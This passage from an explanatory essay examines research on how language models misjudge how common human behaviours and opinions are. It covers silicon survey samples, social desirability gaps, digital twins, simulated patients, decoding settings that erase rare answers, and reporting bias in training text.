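The newest study of norms suggests that models may also overestimate how strict people are. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict average ratings of 150 scenarios in 90 societies, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. All four models predicted lower, apparently stricter, ratings than the survey found, by 0.19 points on average for Claude Opus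 4.6 and 0.64 for GPT-5.4. Some of the gap could come from the sample, however, because most of the survey's participants were students, who may be more lenient than the general population.

Whatever its cause, this error concerns what people condemn. A population may be stricter or more relaxed in its judgments than its behavior suggests, so a model could be wrong about either the judgments or the behavior without being wrong about the other.

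The models also made societies look too similar. Their estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the survey's results did, and the models were often poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behavior. A model's accuracy about the United States is therefore weak evidence that it is accurate about Nigeria or Japan, even for norms.

### Right differences, wrong levels

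Researchers also test whether models can predict treatment effects, meaning how much an intervention changes what people do or say. A study in *Nature* tested this on 70 experiments. Predicting these effects well doesn't show that a model can estimate how common a behavior is.

A treatment effect is a difference between two groups, so an error that is the same in both groups cancels out. Suppose that 30% of people cheat in a game, and that this falls to 20% if they first sign an honesty pledge. A model that predicts 15% and 5% gets the pledge's 10-point effect exactly right, but it underestimates cheating by 15 points in each group, making people look far more honest than they are.

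Correlations can miss even more of a model's error. If a model predicts every treatment effect at twice its true size, its predictions correlate perfectly with the real effects. A high correlation shows that the model ranks interventions well by how effective they are. This is useful for someone choosing between interventions, but much less useful for someone who wants to know how many people cheat.

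GPT-4's predictions for the dictator games show this with real data. Changing the verb from "boost" to "steal" raised altruism by 24 points among real players, and GPT-4 predicted a rise of about 18 points. It estimated the difference fairly well but overestimated altruism under both verbs, by 32 points for "boost" and 26 for "steal". GPT-4 also correctly predicted that fewer people would give anything if they had the option to take.

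Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, had three small open models play 121 games that more than 500 people had played at a festival in Barcelona in 2014. In each game, two players chose at the same time whether to cooperate, and the payoffs varied between games. The cooperation rates of Meta's Llama correlated with the human rates at 0.89.

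The match is impressive for a model that received no description of the people it was simulating, but the mean squared difference between its cooperation rates and the human ones was 0.031, or a typical error of about 18 percentage points per game. The match also depended on the method. When the researchers asked Llama for its choice alone, its cooperation looked almost random. The human pattern appeared once they guided the model through several steps of reasoning and used another model to filter out illogical answers. With the same method, Mistral cooperated 72% of the time, compared with 40% for Llama, and matched the human pattern poorly. Qwen mostly followed the Nash equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing strategy alone.

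These models made their own choices and weren't asked how many people would cooperate. Other studies of this kind have mixed results. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen gave away more than people did in a dictator game. In *Nicer than humans* (2025), Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other, but Llama 3 was mostly uncooperative. *Game-theoretic LLM* (2024) used the rules of a television show in which two contestants choose to split or steal a jackpot. Real contestants split 53% of the time, and the models generally did so less often. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists fifteen comparisons of models and people in strategic games, which also show no consistent lean toward kindness.

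### The missing test

A first version of the direct test would be easy to run. Martuza and colleagues have measured both the cheating rate in the die-roll game and people's beliefs about it. Someone could describe the game to a model and ask what share of participants would lie. An answer well below 30% would make people seem more honest than they are, while one around 44% would match common opinion. Newer models' training data may include the study, so new experiments whose results are not yet public would be better.

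A question about behavior outside the laboratory should name the country as well as the period, because a model asked about "people" may describe Americans. When Eriksson and colleagues left out the name of the society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to those they gave for the United States. For the fourth model, the United States was the second closest.

The model should also estimate how many people would admit to the behavior in an anonymous survey. Martuza's managers did this for six kinds of dishonesty, including shoplifting, insurance fraud and padded expense reports, and Dolan reports that they thought many more people did these things than would admit it. Suppose a model estimates that 30% of American adults used an illegal drug last year and that 25% would admit it. The first estimate is above the survey's 25.3%, but the second suggests that the first reflects the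 survey result plus an allowance for denial. If both estimates are 25%, the model is probably just repeating the survey.

Comparing a model's estimates for undesirable behaviors with its estimates for equally common harmless ones would help to separate flattery from hedging. According to the survey, about 8.5% of adults used an illegal drug other than marijuana in the past year. If a model answers 12%, its signed error is +3.5 points, which looks unflattering. But if it answers 16% for equally common harmless habits, it overestimates drug use less than it overestimates those habits. That would hint at a flattering bias that the signed error alone doesn't show.

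The test should also include good deeds, such as voting or giving to charity, where researchers can check the figures against records. A model that overestimates everything would overestimate both drug use and charitable giving, while one biased toward a flattering picture of people would underestimate drug use and overestimate giving.

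## What simulated survey respondents say

Market researchers and political scientists often want data that looks like survey results, with one row per person, and a silicon sample provides it. Any percentage then comes from counting the simulated answers, and it can be wrong for reasons unrelated to social desirability.

### How to make a silicon sample

Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Random Silicon Sampling*, developed a procedure that needs only a group's overall demographics and no data on individuals. They first took the distribution of eight characteristics from the American National Election Studies, an academic survey of political opinion whose 2020 pre-election sample had 5,441 respondents. The characteristics were race, age, gender, ideology, party, church attendance, interest in politics, and whether the person discusses politics with family and friends.

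A computer program then creates an invented person by drawing a value for each characteristic at random, in the survey's proportions. One example in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (Chapala, Mironov and Deng, 2025) is a 43-year-old Black man who is slightly liberal, politically independent and somewhat interested in politics, and who doesn't go to church. The program puts this description into a prompt, followed by a survey question and its answer options, and the model picks one option. The program does this 5,441 times, with a fresh session for every answer. The researchers then compare the percentages for each answer with those of the real respondents.

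Drawing each characteristic separately can produce unlikely people, such as a very conservative Democrat. This did little harm when Sun and colleagues had GPT-3.5 choose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. In ten repeated samples, between 56.6% and 58.0% of the simulated voters chose Biden, compared with about 59% of the real respondents. Profiles copied from real individuals were slightly less accurate, with 55.6% choosing Biden.

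Vote choice is an easy test because the profile already includes the person's party. On ten other topics, Sun and colleagues found much larger mismatches. The average mismatch across these topics was about two and a half times as large for Black respondents as for White respondents.

### Measuring the direction of the error

Chapala and colleagues repeated the procedure with three newer models: two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. They used the same ten topics, including refugees, gay marriage, gun regulation and health insurance.

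To test whether the models favored respectable answers, five people, including the three researchers, first marked the option that would make a respondent look best to others. For a question about whether the government should spend more, less or the same to help people who can't pay for health insurance, "increase" was the desirable answer, "decrease" the undesirable one and "no change" the safe one. The five initially agreed on seven of the ten questions, and on nine after discussion. They never agreed on a desirable answer about the state of the economy, so none was marked for that question.

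The first measure, Jensen-Shannon divergence, shows how different two sets of percentages are. Let P be the shares of real people who chose each option, Q the shares of simulated people, and M the average of the two. Then

JSD = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

where KL(P, M) is the sum, over all options, of P × log₂(P / M), and KL(Q, M) is the same with Q in place of P. The result is 0 if the percentages are identical and 1 if the two groups have no answers in common.

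If half of real respondents and 80% of simulated ones want more spending on health insurance, and the question has only two options, the divergence is 0.073. It would also be 0.073 if 20% of simulated respondents wanted more spending, although the model would then make people look less compassionate instead of more.

The second measure, the signed desirability gap, distinguishes these cases. For most questions, it is the share of simulated people who gave the desirable answer minus the share of real people who did, so it is +0.30 in the first case and −0.30 in the second. This is the signed error from earlier sections, written as a fraction instead of in percentage points. For answers on an ordered scale, the gap is the difference between the two groups' average positions, divided by the length of the scale. If real people average 3 on a scale from 1 to 5 and simulated people average 4, the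 gap is 1/4, or +0.25.

The table shows the gaps when the models answered the original survey questions. The second column gives the difference between real liberals and real conservatives on the same measure.

| Topic | Liberals minus conservatives | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income inequality | +0.60 | +0.40 | +0.26 | +0.22 |
| Gun regulation | +0.58 | −0.33 | +0.09 | +0.05 |
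| Health insurance | +0.56 | +0.42 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| Climate change | +0.49 | −0.08 | −0.11 | +0.09 |
| Refugees | +0.47 | +0.42 | +0.20 | +0.29 |
| Gay marriage | +0.47 | +0.29 | −0.17 | +0.15 |
| Race diversity | +0.44 | +0.35 | +0.32 | +0.43 |
| Drug addiction | +0.18 | +0.30 | +0.31 | +0.30 |
| Gender roles | +0.05 | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Average | | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.19 |

In 22 of the 27 comparisons, the simulated people gave the socially desirable answer more often than real people did. The gaps can be large in either direction. Llama 8B overstated support for health insurance spending by 42 points and understated support for gun regulation by about 33.

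Llama 70B has the smallest average gap, partly because some of its errors cancel out. On several questions, it gave more desirable and more undesirable answers than real people, who more often chose the moderate option.

As in any survey, some respondents may have pretended to be more welcoming to refugees than they are. If so, the models' answers are further from people's private opinions than the table shows.

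### Political lean

These nine questions are about opinions. Someone who opposes admitting refugees holds a view that is unpopular in some circles but hasn't done anything they need to hide. A model could overstate support for refugees and still describe tax evasion accurately.

The results also have a political explanation. On all nine questions, liberals gave the desirable answer more often than conservatives did. A model that simulates Americans as more liberal than they are would therefore produce positive gaps even if nothing in its training had favored desirable answers. Chapala and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may capture both influences.

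Politics doesn't fully explain the gaps, because they aren't largest where liberals and conservatives disagree most. GPT-4.1-mini has a gap of only 0.05 on gun regulation, one of the most divisive topics, but 0.30 on drug addiction, where the two groups are fairly close.

The gap on drug addiction could come from social desirability bias or from models favoring the most common answer. It appears to be the best evidence for the bias because politics matters little and all three models have a gap of about 0.30. However, the published figures imply that about 70% of real respondents and at least 99% of simulated ones gave the desirable answer. A model that always gave the most common answer would produce the same gap, whether or not that answer was desirable.

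The question on gender roles is even less political. It asks whether it is better, worse or no different if the man works outside the home and the woman takes care of home and family. "Worse" was the desirable answer, and only about 5% of real respondents gave it, compared with about 29% of Llama 8B's simulated respondents. Neither politics nor repeating the majority can explain Llama 8B's figure, but random guessing among the three options could, since it would give 33%. The other two models were close to the human figure.

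A better test would include questions where the respectable answer is the conservative one. Church attendance might work in the United States, at least in communities where people think well of churchgoers. If a model overstated both churchgoing and support for refugees, a left-leaning picture of Americans could not explain both errors.

### Rewording the question

The skew in models' own personality scores is stronger when the context suggests that someone is judging them, according to work by Salecha and colleagues (2024) that Chapala and colleagues cite. This suggested that a less judgmental prompt might help simulated respondents too. Chapala and colleagues tried four changes:

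- **Reformulation.** They asked how "this respondent" would answer instead of what "you" think. On four of the ten questions they also toned down the wording, and in several cases they relabeled the answers.
- **Reverse coding.** They turned the statement around. For example, they asked for agreement with the claim that climate change is unrelated to severe weather.
- **Priming.** They told the model to value logic, objectivity and evidence.
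- **A preamble.** They told the model that there were no correct answers, that nobody would judge it and that it should answer honestly.

They later tested the third-person wording on its own. The table shows how much each change moved the average size of the gap, so negative numbers are improvements. An asterisk marks results whose 95% interval across the questions excludes zero.

| Change | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | GPT-4.1-mini |
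|---|---|---|---|
| Original gap, ignoring sign | 0.314 | 0.178 | 0.198 |
| Full reformulation | −0.065* | +0.043 | −0.050 |
| Third person only | −0.064* | +0.029 | −0.043* |
| Reverse coding (six questions) | +0.012 | +0.157 | +0.114 |
| Priming | −0.051 | −0.018 | +0.042* |
| Preamble | −0.043 | +0.020 | +0.065* |

The third-person wording helped most reliably. It cut the average gap by about a fifth for Llama 8B and GPT-4.1-mini, but didn't help Llama 70B. For Llama 8B, it also reduced the Jensen-Shannon divergence consistently across the questions.

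The preamble, which resembles the assurances survey researchers give human respondents, made GPT-4.1-mini worse. Chapala and colleagues suggest that mentioning honesty and judgment might draw attention to the possibility of evaluation, but they didn't test this. Reverse coding failed partly because a reversed question can become a different question. The reversed item on gender roles asked about a couple who share paid work and housework, and someone can approve of that without disapproving of the traditional arrangement.

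Most of the intervals include zero. The samples are large, so there is little doubt about the result on each question, but nine questions are too few to predict the results on others. Even the successful changes had exceptions. For example, the third-person wording moved Llama 8B's answers on gender roles further from the human ones.

A smaller gap between simulated and human answers can also be misleading. If a model starts out giving too few desirable answers, narrowing the gap means giving more of them. Chapala and colleagues therefore counted a reduction in social desirability bias only if the model originally gave too many desirable answers and both the gap and the divergence fell.

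By this standard, reformulation helped GPT-4.1-mini on climate change, race diversity, drug addiction and gay marriage in both the 2020 and 2024 surveys. It did less well on World Values Survey questions in the Netherlands, Germany and Great Britain. Of the eight questions with a desirable answer, two met the standard in all three countries: one about the environment versus the economy and one about having a strong leader. On government surveillance, GPT-4.1-mini gave too few desirable answers in all three countries even before reformulation.

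Why the third person helps is unclear. The model may answer less as if the user were judging it, or it may agree less readily with a user whose opinion it has guessed. The third person may also change the task from acting as a person to predicting one. This last explanation would fit Plečko and colleagues' finding that models did better when asked directly for a probability, but Chapala and colleagues' experiment doesn't show which of the three is correct.

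Removing the profiles raised GPT-4.1-mini's average divergence from 0.090 to 0.265, but only ideology and party substantially helped the model reproduce differences between groups of real people. Age, gender and race contributed almost nothing, partly because real men and women, for example, gave similar answers to these questions. If a behavior varies strongly with age, a simulated sample that ignored age could get the total right and still be wrong about which age groups do it.

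### Reported behavior

Digital twins offer a more direct comparison, because each has a human counterpart. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions on topics including personality, thinking skills and economic preferences. They then asked 1,784 of these people and their twins new questions, in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. Most of the results come from GPT-4.1.

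In one study, the twins reported using platforms such as Netflix and TikTok less than the real people did. This is one of the few results about reported behavior, and its direction fits social desirability bias, since many people feel they spend too much time on such platforms. Peng and colleagues instead group it with other answers that present technology as safe and under human control, such as the twins' greater acceptance of hiring by algorithm. Most people also have little reason to hide ordinary media use.

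The twins were more likely than their human counterparts to say that people are fair and can be trusted, and they were more willing to pay taxes to improve healthcare for everyone. Their picture of other people may therefore be too favorable, but these answers concern beliefs and intentions, so they don't show that the twins would understate cheating.

Peng and colleagues also measured how well the twins captured differences between individuals. The average correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for simulated people who had only demographic profiles. The correlation was lower for outcomes where social desirability was salient, and the twins appeared more likely to give desirable answers there. This pattern suggests a desirability bias, but a low correlation alone could equally come from answers that err in the undesirable direction.

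In *Exploring Social Desirability Response Bias in Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried to produce the bias in GPT-4. They gave it profiles from four societies, based on the 2022 Gallup World Poll, and added a commitment statement for some of the simulated respondents, expecting it to make their answers more socially desirable. With the statement, scores on an index of socially desirable responding rose, but reported civic engagement fell.

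People tend to exaggerate their civic engagement, so a general shift toward admirable answers should have raised reported civic engagement too. The statement may have changed answers to the index items without changing how the simulated people described their lives, or it may have made GPT-4 more cautious about claiming specific good deeds. Either way, a higher score on a desirability index doesn't show that simulated people will exaggerate their good conduct. Lee and colleagues also found that the statement made little difference to how well GPT-4 predicted real answers.

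### Simulated patients

*Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (Keough, 2026) found that language models overstate depression. Because depression carries a stigma, a model that portrayed people too favorably should understate it. Keough had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7 fill in mental-health questionnaires for 120 demographic profiles, producing 28,800 sets of answers. One questionnaire, the PHQ-8, asks about eight symptoms of depression and is scored from 0 to 24. The prompt told the models to base their answers on how likely the symptoms were in the US population.

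In every group with a population benchmark, the simulated scores averaged 2.8 to 5.5 points too high. About 18.2% of the simulated people scored 10 or more, the usual threshold for moderate depression, compared with 7.5% of adults in a national health survey. These figures exclude the simulated transgender people because the survey has no benchmark for them.

Part of the difference may come from the benchmark, because people may have hidden some symptoms from the interviewers who asked the questions in the main survey data from 2005 to 2018. In the 2021–2023 edition, respondents entered their answers on a computer and the average score was about a point higher, though depression may also have become more common. Even compared with that edition, the smallest overestimate was 1.8 points.

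The prompt also described each person as a "standardized patient", and patients have more symptoms than the general population. Keough estimates that comparing the simulated respondents with people in primary care instead would remove about half of the overall error or somewhat more. An online panel averaged 6.4, close to the simulated 7.0, but such panels tend to overstate depressive symptoms.

The models also produced no severe cases (scores of 20 or more) in 14,400 sets of answers. About 0.6% of adults score that high, so about 86 such cases would be expected. Neither a bias toward healthy answers nor an across-the-board exaggeration of illness would both raise the average by several points and eliminate the severe cases.

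A tendency to avoid the ends of the scale explains both errors better. Real people gave the lowest possible answer to about 75% of the symptom questions and the highest to about 4%. For the simulated people, the figures were 33.5% and 0.9%. Most people have few symptoms, so moving answers toward the middle makes the average person look more depressed and removes the most depressed people from the simulated sample.

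Keough's experiment can't measure how well the models would reproduce real variation, because he asked for the same profile 30 times under each of two prompts rather than for a varied group of individuals. He also had the models complete a three-question screen for risky drinking but didn't compare the answers with a population benchmark, so they don't show whether simulated people drink less than real people.

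### How rare answers vanish

The digital twins' answers also usually varied too little, with a smaller standard deviation than the real people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. This can make people look more moderate without changing the average. Suppose 80 out of 100 people don't drink and the other 20 have 20 drinks a week each, for an average of four. If 100 simulated people each report between three and five drinks, the average can be exactly right, but the simulation has no heavy drinkers. It also has no abstainers, which a bias toward respectable answers would not predict.

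Yes/no questions lose rare answers in a different way. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and software then picks one. For example, 8.5% of American adults used an illegal drug other than marijuana in the past year. Suppose a model correctly estimates that the rate is 40% in a high-risk tenth of the population and 5% among everyone else. These two rates are invented, but they average to 8.5%. A researcher simulates 1,000 people, including 100 in the high-risk group.

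If the software picks "yes" and "no" in proportion to their probabilities, about 85 respondents will say "yes", which is correct. If it always picks the more likely answer, nobody reports drug use, because "no" is more likely even in the high-risk group. The model is not biased toward respectable answers in either case.

Many studies use settings between these extremes. For the two Llama models, Chapala and colleagues set the temperature to 0.6, which raises each probability to the power of 1/0.6 and then rescales the results to add up to one. This makes likely answers more likely, so "yes" would fall from 40% to about 34% in the high-risk group. They also set top-p to 0.9, which discards the least likely answers once the others account for at least 90% of the probability. This would remove "yes" completely for the other 900 people, so the sample would contain about 34 drug users, or 3.4%.

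With these settings, a model can never answer "yes" if that answer's initial probability is below about 21%. Chapala and colleagues asked about opinions with fairly common answers, so this is less of a problem for their study than it would be for one on heroin use. The cutoff also can't explain their results for GPT-4.1-mini, which ran at a temperature of 1 with no such limit.

The same settings would also understate rare good deeds. If 8.5% of people had given blood last year, with the same split between groups, the simulated figure would again be 3.4%, making people look less generous than they are. The settings would overstate conduct that most people engage in. If 60% of drivers in every group had broken the speed limit last week, a temperature of 0.6 would raise the figure to about 66%, and always picking the likelier answer would raise it to 100%. Social desirability bias, by contrast,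 should lower the figures for speeding and drug use and raise the figure for giving blood.

Researchers can avoid this problem by recording the probability of "yes" for each simulated person and averaging the probabilities, instead of picking an answer for each one. In the example, this gives exactly 8.5%. Plečko and colleagues' yes/no format already did this and the models still scored poorly, so picking answers is not the only source of error.

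## What public text records and leaves out

Most of what people do never gets written down. Few people write about their own taxes, for example, because those who evade them usually keep it secret and those who pay in full have nothing to report. A language model learns about both groups from what people do write, so its picture of tax evasion depends on who wrote about it and why, as well as on how common it is.

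### How conduct becomes text

People who write under their own names have good reason to leave out their misdeeds. Most of the cheaters in the online prediction game denied cheating even when researchers asked them privately, and they are unlikely to be more open in a public profile or a memoir. Misdeeds are more likely to appear on anonymous forums. A student who hides drug use from her parents may describe it to strangers, and a forum about drugs attracts people who have something to say about them.

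Journalists and novelists also prefer to write about misconduct, usually that of other people. Ordinary honesty is missing from nearly every kind of text because it is neither shameful nor interesting.

A short formula shows how much these habits matter. Suppose a share π of people do something. Writers mention a fraction a of these people in that respect, and a fraction b of everyone else. The reporting ratio r is a/b, and among all the people mentioned, the share who do it is

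q = πa / (πa + (1 − π)b) = πr / (πr + 1 − π)

Suppose 200 of 1,000 students cheated in an exam, so the true share of cheats, π, is 0.20. If news sites write about 5% of the cheats and 0.5% of the honest students, the ratio of those rates, r, is 10. The news then mentions 10 cheats and 4 honest students, so the share of cheats among the students mentioned, q, is 71%, which is 51 points too high. If the students instead write about themselves under their own names, and 1% of the cheats admit it while 2% of the honest students mention their honesty, r is 0.5. This text mentions 2 cheats and 16 honest students, so q is 11%, which is 9 points too low.

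Nobody can tell from the text alone which of these errors it contains. The formula can be rearranged as

q / (1 − q) = r × π / (1 − π)

Counting mentions gives the left side, but the right side is the product of two unknowns. If half of the students mentioned in a text cheated, the true share is 9% when r is 10, 50% when r is 1, and 67% when r is 0.5. Collecting more text of the same kind would make q more precise but wouldn't narrow that range. To find r, a researcher needs an independent estimate of π, such as one from an anonymous survey, and any false denials in the survey will distort r too.

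Training data mixes many kinds of text. If half of the mentions came from the news and half from the students' own accounts, the combined figure would be 41%. If only about 15% came from the news, the two errors would happen to cancel out and give the correct 20%. Adding more forum posts to the next model's training data could change the figure even if students cheated as much as before.

A high reporting ratio for good deeds makes people look better than they are. People are more likely to write about a donor than about someone who kept the money, especially if the donor gave away everything. This might help explain why GPT-4 predicted that so many dictator-game players would give all their money away, but that is only a guess.

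### Counting murders and breaths

Computer scientists noticed the problem when they tried to extract common sense from web pages. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) gives phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text gathered around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, compared with 725,000 for "breathed" and 610,000 for "hugged".

"Was late" appeared 368,922 times and "was on time" 23,997 times, a ratio of about 15 to 1. If people are late for one appointment in five, writers must be about 60 times as likely to mention a late arrival as a punctual one. If people are late half the time, the figure falls to about 15. These calculations are rough because "was late" also appears in sentences such as "it was late", which are not about punctuality.

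For traffic accidents, Gordon and Van Durme also had real frequencies. The last column of the table divides the mentions by the crashes.

| Vehicle | US crashes in 2006 | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Airplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

A plane crash got about 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash. The text covers more than one year and one country, so the exact ratio means little, but a reader who learned about travel only from this text would badly misjudge the dangers.

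Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons for the distortion. Speakers leave out what listeners already know, a principle from the philosopher Paul Grice, and they prefer topics that interest people. Both reasons lead people to write more about misconduct than about ordinary honesty. But embarrassment may counteract this tendency, even in these counts. "Won the race" appeared more than six times as often as "lost the race", though most races have more losers than winners.

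They also expected the bias to vary by genre, since sports pages, for example, over-report games. They didn't count phrases by genre, so their figures don't show how many mentions of murder came from crime news and how many from novels.

How engineers process text can change the ratio again. Gordon and Van Durme also used Knext, a program that turns sentences into general claims such as "a person may be late". It extracted the claim about lateness 31,168 times and the one about punctuality 14 times, which turned a ratio of 15 to 1 into more than 2,000 to 1. Knext had the opposite effect on murder. It discarded claims that didn't name a victim, and so extracted more claims about breathing than about murder. Developers of language models also filter their training text, so its reporting ratio may differ from the one in what people originally wrote.

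As one remedy, Gordon and Van Durme propose looking for sentences that reveal what the writer expected. "Sally crashed her car into a tree but wasn't hurt" implies that crashes often hurt people. Similarly, "he found a wallet and, to everyone's surprise, returned it" implies that people usually keep wallets they find. The method works well for car crashes, but Martuza and colleagues found that people overestimate how much others cheat. When applied to conduct, the method could therefore replace the bias in the text with a popular misconception.

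### Teenagers on Reddit

Anonymous writing can add to what surveys record about teenage drug use. In *Characterizing the Temporal, Emotional, and Social Patterns of Adolescent Substance Use Discussions*, Hong, Jin and Zhu (2026) analyzed 31,724 posts about substance use written between 2018 and 2023 on a Reddit forum for teenagers. Teenagers who would lie on a school questionnaire may write more freely there. The forum may also include some who have left school, whom school surveys miss.

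Software classified 47.5% of the posts as positive, 46.5% as negative and only 6% as neutral. This would be consistent with teenagers posting when something has excited or upset them. If so, uneventful drug use is more common than the posts suggest. Sadness and fear were the most prominent emotions, but six of the seven emotions the software could choose from were negative. The most frequent words included "weed", "vape" and "alcohol", but also "heroin", "LSD" and "cocaine", which far fewer teenagers use.

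Posting rose on weekends and between 9 p.m. and 2 a.m., which Hong and colleagues link to a lack of adult supervision. But the timestamps were in UTC, the international reference time, and they don't mention converting them to local time. If they didn't, those hours would be 4 p.m. to 9 p.m. in New York in winter.

The posts can't show how many teenagers use drugs. The dataset contains only posts about substance use, so there is no count of forum members who never mentioned it, and one member could have written fifty posts. Hong and colleagues point out that Reddit's users live mostly in North America and Europe and tend to be better educated and better off than average. They also warn that users may exaggerate, conceal or invent their experiences.

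The posts therefore miss teenagers who use drugs but don't write about it, and most teenagers who don't use drugs. A model that learned from these posts could write a convincing account of a 16-year-old frightened by a bad experience with drugs, but have no basis for estimating how many 16-year-olds use them.

### Do models repeat the bias?

A model can combine information from many passages, so it need not repeat the frequencies in its training text. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tested this on three early language models. They gave the models unfinished sentences such as "The person is ..." and compared the scores of possible next words with phrase counts and with how often things happen in an average American life. The list covered about twenty actions and events, from blinking to being murdered. The table shows three of them as shares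 of each source's total.

| Action or event | Real life | Phrase counts | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing | 24.2% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 0.03% |
| Being arrested | almost 0% | 5.1% | 0.5% | 9.9% | 0.3% |
| Being murdered | almost 0% | 3.0% | 5.2% | 7.9% | 0.1% |

The distance from the real frequencies, where 0 is a perfect match, was 2.94 for the phrase counts, 3.08 for RoBERTa, and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2. The models were further from reality than the raw text, and Shwartz and Choi concluded that they amplify its bias. But the amplification was uneven; RoBERTa nearly doubled the share for being arrested, while BERT and GPT-2 reduced it to about a tenth or less.

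The real-life figure for arrests is wrong because Shwartz and Choi treated an annual rate as a lifetime rate. Correcting it would raise the average from 0.03 arrests per lifetime to about 2.5, which is still tiny compared with 660 million breaths.

The models also exaggerated consequences. In some settings, GPT-2 continued a story about a man who got a parking ticket with his arrest.

A model's next-word probabilities are a poor substitute for asking it how common something is. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) explains that word probabilities match event probabilities only if the language itself is unbiased. When a model answers a question, its word probabilities instead reflect which answer would be the best response. Even in newer models, word probabilities are a crude guide to real events. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) tested 35 base models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen,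 and found that their predictions don't reliably separate impossible events from improbable ones.

Larger models have overcome some reporting bias. People write "green banana" more often than "yellow banana" because readers already assume that bananas are yellow. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested models on the typical colors of 521 objects. The color that appears most often with the object in Google's collection of books was correct for 36.3% of them. GPT-2 got 36.1% right, while Google's much larger PaLM got 64.9% after seeing five examples. For objects with a single typical color, the largest version of GPT-3 got 82.3% right, compared with 43.9% for the book counts.

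Liu and colleagues suggest that large models may have learned what "most" means, since the prompt asked about the color of most bananas. Models could similarly learn about conduct from sentences that begin "most people". But someone who writes that most people cheat on their taxes has seen very few tax returns, so the claim rests on much less observation than a claim about the color of most bananas.

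People who caption pictures rarely mention how many objects a picture contains, where they are or what is absent. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) studied how this affects models that learn from images and their captions. In LAION, a dataset of about two billion captioned images, only about 0.1% of captions described a spatial relation visible in the picture. Open-source models averaged 54 points below humans on questions about numbers, positions, time and absence, and neither larger models nor more data closed the gap. Annotators mentioned numbers and positions two to three times as often when the instructions asked for these details.

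Public text tends to leave out honest conduct much as it leaves out absences. Few people write about the exam in which they didn't cheat, just as people don't caption a picture of a cat and a dog with "there are no parrots". A model can learn that bananas are yellow because enough people mention it somewhere. For private conduct, the equivalent would be a published measurement of how common it is.

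### Survey tables in the training text

Measurements of behavior also reach the training text through government tables, news reports and encyclopedias. Even if people rarely write about their own drug use, a news report can state a national survey's figure for it. That figure includes the error from respondents who misreported their use.

A model may repeat an outdated survey figure, because writers have had more time to quote older editions of a survey than newer ones. Gordon and Van Durme noted a similar problem after George Bush left office, when the web still contained a great many statements that he was president.

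A model can state the right figure and still produce an unrealistic silicon sample. To answer as a 22-year-old man, it can draw on what such men write and what others write about them, so the reporting ratio matters again. Training a model to predict text doesn't force the answers of 1,000 simulated men to match the published rate. To test this directly, researchers could take a model that states the correct rate of drug use, have it simulate a representative sample, and compare the share of simulated people who report using drugs with that rate.

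### Simulated belief in false claims

The closest evidence on how training text might distort simulated people concerns misinformation. In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) used three online surveys. In these, 486 Americans judged false claims about health, 377 judged claims about climate change, and 708 South Koreans judged claims about pandemic politics. One claim was that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals. Participants reported whether they believed each claim and would share it, so the study measures beliefs and intentions rather than misconduct.

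The researchers then gave each participant's profile to several models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4.1, which answered the same questions in the participant's place. The profile covered demographics, attitudes, media habits and the people the participant talked to. The table shows the rank correlation between belief and willingness to share, which would be 1 if people who believed the claims more were always more willing to share them.

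| Survey | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Climate change | 0.42 | 0.96 |
| Pandemic politics | 0.34 | 0.75 |

People often keep their beliefs to themselves, or pass on a story they doubt because it is entertaining or fits their group. Choi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people shared 16% of headlines despite judging them inaccurate. If simulated people share only what they believe, they are more sincere than real people, but the correlation alone doesn't show this. Choi and colleagues' other measures give the size of the gap between real and simulated answers but not its direction, so we can't determine from them whether the models flattered people.

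The simulated answers were also too predictable. Statistical models based on the profiles explained 4% to 23% of the variation in real people's answers, but 58% to 86% of the variation in simulated ones. Attitudes such as trust in science accounted for much of the explained variation in the simulated answers. Information about friends and contacts accounted for almost none of it, although it helped predict the real answers.

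Part of the difference probably comes from averaging. Choi and colleagues averaged the answers of all their models for each profile before calculating these figures, but did not average the real answers across respondents. Averaging removes random variation, which raises both the correlations and the predictability.

Choi and colleagues looked for a cause by first examining about 42,600 explanations that models gave for their answers. Political leaning and trust in science came up most often, and friends and contacts much less. They then searched the public training data of OLMo, a family of open models, for passages that mention misinformation together with each feature of the profiles. Trust in science, social media use and health literacy appeared frequently in the 187 passages they found. This fits the idea that models give too much weight to explanations that people often write about.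 Scholars and journalists write more about distrust of science than about whether a person's friends know each other.

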